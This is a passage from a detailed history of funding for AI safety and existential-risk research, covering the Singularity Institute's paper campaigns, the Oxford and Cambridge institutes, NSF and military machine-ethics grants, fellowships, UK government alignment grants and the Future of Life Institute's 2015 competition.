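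A later account at first seems to conflict with these figures. In 2011 a reader asked in the comments on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011) what had become of the papers. Another commenter replied that only two had been "specifically funded" and that the campaign had mostly raised general funds. This was almost certainly Carl Shulman, who wrote several of the institute's papers. The commenter mentions joint work with Anders Sandberg and with Bostrom, and the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists a 2010 conference paper by Shulman and Sandberg.

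The two accounts are compatible. If both papers cost about as much as the one on anthropic reasoning, they would have used about $12,000 of the $21,545. The list also included things other than papers, such as grants for visitors, and some donors may have given to proposals that never reached their full budget. The hard takeoff donor seems to have assumed that the matching money went to the same proposals as the original gifts. If it did, the earmarked total would have doubled to about $43,000, but more than three quarters of the money would still have been general support.

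### What became of the papers

Shulman's answer went through the list item by item. About a year and a half after the campaign opened, the position was this:

| Proposal | State in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | A conference accepted the paper, but the organisers then cancelled the conference and the paper needed a new venue. Daniel Dewey had also written a book chapter on the subject |
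| Whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) and AGI | Shulman and Sandberg had submitted an article to a journal's special issue and presented the work at several places |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | The authors had submitted a chapter to the same book as Dewey |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | An outside author never delivered. A second author had not finished |
| The coherence of human goals | A paper appeared at AGI-10, a conference on artificial general intelligence |
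| Software minds and economic growth | A paper appeared at a European conference on computing and philosophy, without earmarked donations. The authors were still developing it |
| Two papers for a special issue of *Minds and Machines* | Money for these predated the Challenge. Work stalled when the journal cancelled the issue |
| Questions and answers about the singularity, and introductory web pages | A version of the first existed, and an introductory page for academics was online |
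| Grants for visitors | The institute had spent the money |

None of the proposed papers had appeared in a journal. Some of this was bad luck, since the institute could not have foreseen that two venues would disappear. But Shulman also admitted to a "substantial planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. The institute had found it harder than expected to get skilled people, both visitors and outsiders, to make progress. An estimate of 1.25 months for a paper looks very optimistic beside this record, although it covered only working time, not the wait for editors' decisions.

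Shulman said that the planned system for reporting to donors had "failed badly". This seriously weakened a scheme based on informed choice, because a donor who had picked a paper in 2010 could not easily tell whether to pick another. The notice *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* had invited supporters to discuss targeted donations for future projects, and some people made them. Peter Platzer, for instance, gave $2,500 towards a book on rational thinking about the singularity. The institute later removed the list of proposals from its website.

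### Choosing people: the Visiting Fellows

The Challenge relied partly on visitors who came through the Visiting Fellows programme. In the summer of 2009 the institute brought 15 people from LessWrong together in a large house in Santa Clara, California, to work on papers, websites and other projects. It then began to take people throughout the year. Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) asked for people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. It listed 14 other useful traits, including brilliance at mathematics, extraversion, a legal background and any competence that the institute needed but had not yet realised it needed.

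Applicants sent a short email about why they were interested, what skills they had and what evidence supported them. They could add a CV and ideas for projects. Staff read the email and decided whether to ask for more. The call described no panel or scoring scheme. It explained that the first step was easy because reading an extra application took the institute little effort, while missing a capable person could be a great loss. Salamon had found that some brilliant people never applied because they doubted they were good enough, and she told people with such doubts to apply and let the institute decide.

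Several readers recognised themselves in this. They said an older page by Yudkowsky on the qualities he wanted in a Friendly AI programmer had persuaded them that the institute wanted only geniuses. Yudkowsky replied that the page concerned a much smaller group and needed updating, and that Salamon and Vassar could work with a far wider range of people than he could.

Nineteen people had written in when Salamon first gave a count. She expected to send most of them an initial response within three days, but one person who wrote in January complained of having heard nothing.

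Fellows received room, board and, if needed, airfare. They received no stipend, which kept the programme cheap but probably limited who could come. A Swedish software developer used five weeks of holiday to take part in 2009. The developer helped with papers by Shulman and Nick Tarleton and with *The Uncertain Future*, a website that let visitors combine their own probability estimates about new technology. The developer said applicants did not have to agree with the institute's views, and thought strong motivation mattered most.

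The programme was better at finding people than at finishing papers. Fellows and staff presented several papers at philosophy and computing conferences in 2009, and some participants returned, volunteered or became donors. But the programme could not by itself supply researchers with the experience to get articles through journal review.

The institute was also informal about funding outside research. In the 2011 discussion, a reader asked whether it had any procedure for moving money to another team that proved more promising. A defender of the institute answered that it had no large reserves to move, and that donors could easily send their money elsewhere. The reader still thought published criteria would help, because without them outside researchers might expect the institute to judge their work unfavourably as competition for the same donors.

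### What a paper might be worth

By 2011 some supporters wanted the institute to buy far more papers, and to place them in computer science journals. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* grew out of an evening's discussion at a training camp on rationality. It set out a deliberately crude model in which one AI researcher, chosen at random, makes the decisive discovery, and humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. The value of a dollar spent on papers is then

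reduction in risk per dollar = (A × R) ÷ (100 × C)

where A is the risk from AI, R is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade, and C is the cost of a paper. The post put A at 10 per cent, R at 30 per cent and C at $100,000, the yearly cost of a graduate student. This gives a reduction of three in a billion for each dollar. With seven billion people alive, it amounts to 21 expected lives per dollar, although a slip in the post's arithmetic turned this into about two.

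The writer was rightly suspicious of such a large number. Yudkowsky objected that worrying about safety does not teach a researcher how to build a safe AI. At best the researcher stops and another carries on, so persuasion only delays development. Shulman added that commercial or military competition would favour reckless teams over careful ones, which makes it wrong to treat the discoverer as a randomly chosen researcher. Another reader tried to quantify these points and estimated two reductions, by factors of about 10 and 30, which together cut the estimate by a factor of about 300.

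That would still leave one expected life for every $14 or so, but this figure reflects the model's assumptions more than the value of the papers. It depends almost entirely on R, for which nobody had evidence. When a reader asked for a historical case of someone changing a discipline's priorities by paying for a batch of papers, the only example offered was the tobacco industry, which had paid the psychologist Hans Eysenck to study whether personality was linked to cancer. Another reader wondered what an eleventh paper on the dangers of AI could add to the first ten. The post's writer suggested more technical subjects, such as the stability of different goal systems, which would spread concern about safety without arguing for it directly.

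### The Briggs commission

In 2012, under Muehlhauser, the institute tried a more expensive way to get a paper. It chose a subject, timeless decision theory, and looked for an established academic who could write about it. It agreed to pay the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 for an introductory article, which had to be published in one of a set list of journals. The same sum would have paid for three papers at the prices of the 2010 Challenge.

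The subject was Yudkowsky's own theory, which is easiest to understand through Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

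Under causal decision theory, a choice is judged only by what it can cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the player should take both and gain an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. Under evidential decision theory, the choice also counts as evidence about what is in the closed box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the player should take one.

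*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) treats the player as a computation whose result can also appear elsewhere, such as in the predictor's model of the player. The player should therefore choose as if fixing the result in both places, which means taking one box. The theory does not always match evidential decision theory. In Solomon's problem, a choice is correlated with a bad outcome only because both have a common cause, such as a gene. Avoiding the choice would not remove the gene, so timeless decision theory gives the same answer as causal decision theory. Yudkowsky also argued that his theory leads to mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

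One supporter was surprised that a single paper could cost so much. Muehlhauser answered that this one was particularly hard to write and would take many months even for someone as skilled as Briggs, who had to reduce about 200 pages of material to the 20 or 30 that a journal would accept. Another supporter, who was familiar with academic philosophy, thought an article by Briggs would attract more attention in that field than dozens by other people. The price may have been fair, since the institute was also paying for Briggs's reputation.

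Comparisons with other funders gave mixed results. One reader had recently written a paper for the US Department of Defense that cost $2,000 a page, and had received about a quarter of that. Briggs's article would cost between $667 and $1,000 a page. Another reader pointed to the American Educational Research Association, which offered up to $20,000 for a one-year project and did not allow universities to take overhead. But academics often combine five or six such grants, each covering less than a fifth of their salary, so the grant and the payment for Briggs's article may not have bought the same amount of time.

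The objection to the condition about journals was stronger, because an author can promise to write and submit an article but not that referees will accept it. The educational association asked only for a final report good enough to submit. Review can also take years, and readers worried that an author paid only on acceptance might wait a very long time for the money. A defender of the arrangement replied that the ability to get into a good journal was perhaps the most valuable thing the institute was paying for. That is a reason to choose an author with a strong record, but the author still bears the risk of rejection or delay.

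Someone also asked what would happen if Briggs concluded that the theory did not work. Muehlhauser said that the institute would welcome a rigorous attack, and that one of the other papers he had in mind was a set of objections to Yudkowsky's proposal about extrapolated volition. He said that anyone who made an argument precise enough to refute it would have done at least half of the institute's work. Another supporter thought a negative result might be the best value for money, since it would save years of research on a mistaken idea. A third doubted that the institute would drop the theory because one philosopher had failed to defend it.

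It is unclear whether Briggs's article ever appeared. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it had published *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, a shorter treatment of timeless decision theory by Alex Altair, then a research fellow at the institute. The paper introduced readers to the theory, but it was not the article in an established journal that the institute had agreed to pay for.

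### Prizes for finished work

One critic of the Briggs commission proposed a prize instead. The institute would pick a topic and offer as much as it was willing to spend for the best paper. It could advertise in philosophy, computer science, statistics, economics and psychology, and might persuade a journal or an academic press to publish the best eight or ten entries together. A funder that approaches one researcher has to know in advance who is good, and will overlook capable people who aren't famous.

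The opposing argument was that one very good researcher might produce more than many people willing to work without guaranteed payment. The critic accepted that this was possible and suggested testing it by splitting the $20,000 into a $10,000 commission and a $10,000 prize, then comparing the results. The test would have been useful, though it could not have settled much with only one payment of each kind.

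In the 2011 discussion, a sceptic had made a less friendly offer, promising the institute $10 for every peer-reviewed paper on AI safety and $20 for a technical one on the design of Friendly AI. The sceptic did not expect to pay even once in the next 50 years. The sums were a joke, but paying only for results suits a doubtful donor, and the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–18 later used this approach in earnest.

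Somebody must still judge the entries, and Open Philanthropy used a panel for its 2023 essay contest on AI. The rules described several ways an essay could inform a panellist's thinking, such as changing their estimate of when AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was, clarifying a concept, or identifying a point that a disagreement depended on. A reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) asked whether any entry had changed a panellist's mind. The reader added that a negative answer would also be worth publishing, because it would show other funders whether such contests were useful.

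The choice of topic can matter more than the choice between a prize and a grant. A later cost-effectiveness model compared several programmes by the quality-adjusted years of research they would cause. Its estimate for a real $65,000 contest on detecting hidden behaviour deliberately planted in AI models was about 390 such years per million dollars, compared with about 170 for paying an established scientist to work on the same problem. The estimate for a hypothetical $50,000 prize for research on AI that avoids seeking power was 9,900, roughly 25 times the figure for the real contest. These figures depend heavily on the model makers' opinions about which research is relevant, so a funder who disagreed with them could reach a very different ranking.

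## Private gifts and government grants inside universities

Donors to the Singularity Institute gave money to the people who would spend it, whereas donors to a university give it to the researchers' employer. The researchers must follow the university's rules on hiring, pay and accounts, whatever the donor intended. In return, they gain academic standing and can apply for government grants.

### James Martin's gift to Oxford

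The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew out of a gift with much wider aims. In June 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had become a writer on the future, paid for a new interdisciplinary research school at Oxford. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) puts the gift at £60 million. The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, puts it at more than £70 million and says it was the largest the university had received up to then.

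FHI received a small part of this. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, says the school had £3 million a year to spend. It gave most of its institutes three years of funding based on project outlines with clear objectives.

Access to the donor probably mattered more than the formal step. The philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. FHI staff used to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, but according to Ough, Bostrom remembers no single turning point. Neither account mentions outside reviewers.

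Reviewers might well have turned the idea down. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its first researchers, says academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline. At the beginning FHI had none of these. Sandberg gives these sums for its main later income as well as the founding grant:

| Period | Source | Sum | Purpose or terms |
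|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Martin's school | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor | A programme on long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | Joint research on risk models in insurance |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2015 | FLI | $1.8 million | Awards to FHI researchers in its AI safety competition |
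| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million | A project on decisions under radical uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |

The James Martin School changed how it chose projects before making its second large payment. In 2010 it ran a matched-funding round, in which outside donors also had to contribute, and selected the 19 projects that best met its criteria (James Martin School, 2010). The timing suggests that FHI's new programme was one of them.

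Sandberg estimated that 60 per cent of FHI's money up to 2016 came from Martin's school, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. These shares seem to leave out EU funding for a project on the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, since the sums in the table give roughly the same split without it. The project was FHI's first major piece of work. FHI's staff produced the required "deliverables" and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about.

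FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in those years, yet it reported 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Some of this work had little to do with existential risk. FHI did it because donations were short, but one staff member worried that it would put off potential donors. The Amlin research produced a scoring system for the risk that many insurers would rely on the same flawed model, but Sandberg says it was also "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it on to another collaboration.

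The university also had a say in who did the research. Members of the philosophy faculty sat on FHI's appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work other academics would understand. Dismissing a permanent employee was almost impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. But Martin's money gave staff much of the freedom that supporters of independent institutes wanted. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals.

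### Open Philanthropy's grants and the closure of FHI

FHI became much richer after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sold well. In 2017 it received £1,620,452 in general support, which Good Ventures says FHI planned to use mainly to build up its reserves and hire staff. In 2018 it received an award worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, which Nick Beckstead, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, investigated. A committee set the size of a later grant of $939,263 for doctoral students by aggregating its members' judgements.

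The 2018 award was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the funders committed £6 million initially and set the rest aside for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy made the remaining money conditional on successful hiring. This is a sensible precaution when a small institute wants to grow quickly, because it keeps the donor from paying for empty posts. But the faculty controlled hiring, so it could stop the institute from using the money without refusing the gift.

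The faculty had too few administrators to hire people quickly, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. Open Philanthropy eventually committed $12,250,810, perhaps 70 per cent of the grant's maximum at 2018 exchange rates, and Sandberg says a large part of the grant remained unspent. FHI negotiated some exceptions to the freeze. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars under 2021.

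FHI's staff had many complaints about the university's administration. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into an account FHI could spend from. University pay scales left a Yale law graduate in a junior administrative job that paid very little. A more serious loss came during the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit, who ran a forecasting project at FHI, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen.

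FHI's largest team, which studied the governance of AI, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well.

The university has explained little, telling Ough only that it regularly considers how best to organise research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the institute's side, though some people who worked there put part of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scholars programme, resigned in 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg accepts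 that FHI did not invest enough in university politics.

Two scandals probably made things worse, though both came too late to explain the freeze that began in 2020. FHI staff had been spending time with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed in 2022, and in January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

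Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on the topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI's accounts support this, since the institute did much of its founding work on small grants and could not spend its largest one. They also suggest something Sandberg's advice leaves out, which is that the host university may impose many restrictions even when the donor imposes none. A donor who wants the researchers to be free therefore has to negotiate with the university as well as with them.

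### The Cambridge centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had a donor among its founders. Jaan Tallinn, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price announced it in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report from 2013, says that Tallinn provided seed money but does not give the amount. The money would pay for lectures, workshops, staff time spent applying for grants, and part of the acting manager's time at FHI, which could then hire part-time staff to cover some of the work. A Cambridge research centre for the arts and social sciences agreed to house CSER and handle its logistics.

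The founders used a private gift to seek public money. In January 2013 they and FHI asked the European Research Council to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year programme to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta. The proposal passed two rounds of assessment but failed in the final round.

The result partly supports both sides of the argument over academic funders. Reviewers took existential risk seriously enough to rank the proposal highly, although this team was far more eminent than most applicants. But the proposal was not funded, and CSER still needed donors. Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and the investor Victoria Elenowitz agreed to add to Tallinn's gift, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER funding update new sponsors*. Their money was again partly for writing grant applications.

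CSER then obtained research funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a project under Price from October 2015 to September 2018. The researchers were to start with a rough model of what studying and managing extreme risks would require, try out parts of it, and improve it as they learned. This plan was loose for an earmarked grant, but it suited a subject without agreed methods. Also in 2015, FLI's competition funded a centre for AI strategy shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

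CSER also played a large part in winning the biggest Cambridge grant. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in most disciplines, held a competition and chose four new research centres, offering each up to £10 million over ten years (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Cambridge's was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the leaders of the partner groups.

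Applicants for a Leverhulme Research Centre grant may have to be selected first by their university and then by the Leverhulme Trust. In a later round, with a deadline in April 2021, each university could submit only one application. University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres* explains that an internal panel would choose it from five-page descriptions. A proposal on AI could therefore lose to one on ancient manuscripts before the trust had seen either. The trust asked for higher-risk research, which should have helped proposals on unusual subjects if their university submitted them.

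The new centre's subject was wider than CSER's. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, as saying that the new centre would build on CSER's work on the risks of advanced AI and put those risks "in a broader context". That context included different kinds of intelligence, responsible development and autonomous weapons. Applicants had been asked to propose a new field of research, and a proposal for a centre devoted only to human extinction might have been less persuasive.

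Both centres have outlasted FHI. Since November 2023 Cambridge has housed them, together with a third centre on AI, in its Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Leverhulme centre started in 2016, so its ten years of funding should be ending about now.

### The National Science Foundation and the Andersons

The US government began funding machine ethics in small amounts in 2005. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, received their first National Science Foundation award with a colleague, Chris Armen. It provided $110,631 over two years. The award record, *Towards Machine Ethics*, says that relying on machine intelligence to change the world "without some restraint can be dangerous".

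Yudkowsky could have written that sentence, but the work that followed was much more modest. The Andersons planned two prototypes for limited domains. One would learn how to weigh conflicting duties. Such a system gives an action points for each duty it fulfils, subtracts points for each it violates, and learns from example cases how much each duty should count. The Andersons also promised a website, a paper answering objections to machine ethics, and a symposium in the autumn of 2005. The field first defined its scope at that symposium, so a government grant helped to start the field.

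NSF classed the award as a Small Grant for Exploratory Research, a type that its staff could approve without outside review. The Andersons' next award, for $76,243 from 2011 to 2015, came under the successor scheme, which had the same exemption. Ephraim Glinert was the programme officer for both awards and for a later one to test the approach on a real robot. The best-known civilian grants in machine ethics therefore depended heavily on one official who liked the idea, and they don't fit the usual contrast between government peer review and a private donor's personal judgement.

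By 2010 the Andersons had programmed a small humanoid robot to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to tell a doctor that the patient had refused. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010) says it was the first robot programmed to behave ethically. The robot could derive a principle from experts' judgements about particular cases, but only in this narrow setting, where few duties applied and people largely agreed about the cases.

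The National Science Foundation (NSF) asks all applicants how society will benefit. The Andersons answered that ethical robots could take over dangerous or unpleasant work and that people might accept them more readily. In the record of the second award, NSF adds that the research should "alleviate concerns with autonomous systems" and strengthen public support for developing them. At about the same time, the Singularity Institute was raising money to make people more concerned, but about very different machines, so both aims could be reasonable. Only the Andersons' aim was an obvious fit for an agency that also wanted the technology to succeed.

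### Military money for robot ethics

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that it had been "a hard sell". When he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody ridiculed him. The grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he thought its size might reflect the department's level of enthusiasm.

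The money paid for a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of three graduate students and a smaller share of an undergraduate's. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), the final report to the Army, describes two pieces of work. The first was an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Of the participants, 56 per cent thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life in war, two thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 per cent thought a robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. The sample leaned towards young, well-educated Western men who liked robots, so the general public may have been more hostile.

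The second was a control system that would keep an armed robot within the laws of war. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Before firing, an "ethical governor" checks whether a human has given the robot an obligation to engage the target.
2. It then checks whether the laws of war or the rules of engagement prohibit the attack. If they do, the robot holds its fire.
3. A "responsibility advisor" tells the operator why the robot has refused. The operator can always stop the robot from firing, but two people must sign off before it fires against its own judgement.
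4. The system reports any such override to military lawyers, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

Another component changed the robot's later behaviour after a violation, in a way that Arkin modelled on guilt.

The Army's needs shaped this design in two ways. Treaties and rules of engagement already specified what the robot should do, so Arkin could leave aside the central question of Friendly AI, which is what goals a machine should have when nobody has written the rules. Arkin also assumed that people would remain able to overrule the machine, which was reasonable for a battlefield robot in 2009 but would not be for an AI much more capable than its operators. The survey covered whether armies should use such weapons at all, and more than half of the participants opposed the use for which Arkin was designing. The Army, however, had paid for a way to use them legally.

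Arkin's project met its goals and produced a journal article, six refereed conference papers and the material for a book. None of the papers proposed in the Singularity Institute's 2010 Challenge had appeared in a journal after a year and a half, though Arkin had three times as much money and an established laboratory. One of his six conference papers appeared at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, so the two communities had some contact. Arkin received little or no feedback from the Defense Department after handing in the work and did not know whether it intended to use the system.

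In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years, 25 times Arkin's grant, to a group of universities led by Tufts for research on moral competence in robots. The researchers had broader questions than Arkin's, about what moral competence consists of in people and how a robot could reason about conflicting obligations. In one of their examples, a robot carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded marine. The robot still has a mission from a human commander, and the difficulty is deciding when to depart from it.

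### Fellowships for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship supported doctoral students in machine learning and gave them a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable.

For the 2020 class, Open Philanthropy chose ten students from more than 380 applicants, a success rate below 3 per cent. It expected to spend about $2.3 million over five years, or $46,000 per student per year, depending on tuition fees and exchange rates. There were four criteria:

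- academic excellence
- technical knowledge
- careful reasoning
- interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research

Two members of staff, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey, investigated the grant. Dewey had worked on AI safety at FHI.

The first two criteria resemble those of any doctoral scholarship. The last could exclude an outstanding student with no interest in the long term, but it concerns intentions, which applicants can exaggerate and may later change. Several winners in 2020 had projects only loosely connected with safety. One was looking for ways to train neural networks faster, and another wanted to make the best machine learning models cheaper to build. Dan Hendrycks, by contrast, was already working on how to measure whether a model shares human values, and later co-founded the Center for AI Safety.

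Universities had already done much of the selection. Four of the ten students were at Stanford, two were at Berkeley, and the rest were at Oxford, Toronto, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. One was a Rhodes Scholar. Most would probably have finished their doctorates without the fellowship, so its effect depended on whether the money and the company of other fellows changed what they worked on. Open Philanthropy planned one or two gatherings a year for this purpose. Outside funding also gives students more freedom to disagree with a supervisor whose grant would otherwise support them, although the supervisor still has to approve the thesis.

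### Public programmes from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 NSF opened a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to explain how they would produce evidence that a system that learns from data is safe, including in situations unlike those it was trained on. Outside experts reviewed the proposals through NSF's usual process, so Open Philanthropy gained the use of a review system that would have been expensive for it to build. The first awards, in autumn 2023, totalled $10.9 million. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024.

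Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a faster process. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits. According to the institute's *Grants*, applicants first send a statement of eligibility and a short expression of interest, and hear within two to four weeks whether they are shortlisted. They then spend about two weeks improving the full application with a "research sponsor" from the institute, and the institute decides within another four weeks. The whole process can take less than three months, compared with NSF's target of six months.

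The fund asks for research that would not happen without its money. Few government programmes make this condition so explicit, though applicants have an incentive to say that their work meets it. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, but will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The same institute runs the Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Companies could apply as well as universities and nonprofits, on additional terms. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* sets out the timetable for the first round:

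| Step | Planned date in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deadline for expressions of interest | 10 September |
| Applicants learn whether they are on the shortlist | 17 September |
| Deadline for full applications, after four weeks' work with a research sponsor | 15 October |
| Decisions | 5–19 November |

One week is very little time to sift an open international call, so a good idea with a poor summary could easily have failed at the first stage. The four weeks with a sponsor suited the project's aim of attracting people from fields that had never considered alignment, because a sponsor could explain what they were missing. NSF's reviewers, by contrast, judge the proposal as submitted, and their advice helps only if the applicant tries again. However, the institute helps write the proposals it then chooses between, and its sponsors may steer applicants towards questions the sponsors already think important.

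The fund had grown to £27 million by 20 February 2026, when ministers announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also funders. The average grant is about £450,000. In dollars, that is more than Arkin's Army grant and the Andersons' first two NSF awards combined. Recipients can also get computing power, which researchers in 2006 hardly needed.

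When the government announced the grants, it expected to hold a second round. By August 2026 the AI Security Institute had closed applications to The Alignment Project and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

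## The open competition run by the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened an international competition for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Private donors funded it, but FLI awarded the grants much as NSF does, using a public call, outside reviewers and a panel. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls the competition the first explicit attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

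### The Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's gift

The competition grew out of a three-day conference in Puerto Rico at the start of that month. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, paid for the whole event. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants. The conference led to a document on research priorities and an open letter calling for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people signed the letter.

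CSER, the Cambridge centre, announced on 15 January 2015 that one of its advisers, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was giving $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run. Musk said he was donating because he agreed with the "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015).

Four years earlier, Karnofsky had told the Singularity Institute that famous experts mostly ignored its arguments. The letter largely removed that objection to the subject itself, and Musk considered the letter reason enough to donate. But its signatories had endorsed only a general idea, so FLI still needed a way to choose between projects.

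### The call and its criteria

The Future of Life Institute published its call on 22 January, a week after Musk's gift. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million from the gift in two categories. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would pay a small group to work on a focused question for up to three years. Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would establish research centres on AI policy, including forecasting.

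Proposals had to be "topical" and "impactful". A topical proposal aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still help if AI became far more capable than it was then. This could include work on present-day problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps. Computer scientists could study verification (whether a system meets its formal requirements) or validity (whether a system that meets them might still behave badly). FLI also welcomed work on machine ethics, autonomous weapons, employment and education.

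An impactful proposal promised a large benefit per dollar. FLI listed eight things to take into account:

- intellectual merit, rigour and originality
- the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success
- the likelihood of opening up new lines of research
- whether the team could do the work in the time available
- the team's qualifications
- the grant's effect on careers
- cost-effectiveness
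- the effect on other researchers and the public

Multiplying a project's chance of success by the value of that success allows risky ideas to compete with safer ones. A project with a 10 per cent chance of success can rank level with one that has a 50 per cent chance if its success would matter five times as much. Nobody could measure either quantity in such a new field, so reviewers must have relied mostly on their own judgement. They could compare costs, though, and the emphasis on benefit per dollar gave cheap projects an advantage.

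The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not want to pay for work that other funders would support. The call said that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor one for NSF, for the US military's research agency DARPA or for a company's research budget. FLI's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) also warned against "fishing for money", which meant presenting an existing research programme as if it fitted the call. FLI promised to reject such proposals and to stop funding any it had accepted by mistake.

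Anyone in any country could apply. The principal investigator needed no particular qualifications, although reviewers would take qualifications into account. People without an institution, whom NSF's rules exclude, could send in a first proposal. If they reached the next stage, they had to find an organisation to receive the money, and FLI offered to suggest some.

### What FLI took from a physics funder

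FLI could write a call so quickly because two of its founders had already written several. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, both cosmologists, had set up the Foundational Questions Institute in 2005 to fund research on questions such as the nature of time. The institute, now called FQxI, started with about $6 million from the John Templeton Foundation. Tegmark told Physics Today (2005) that it would emphasise new approaches governments were less likely to support. In *The Foundational Questions Institute*, Aguirre (2006) wrote that it would allow researchers to work on very deep questions "when otherwise they could not".

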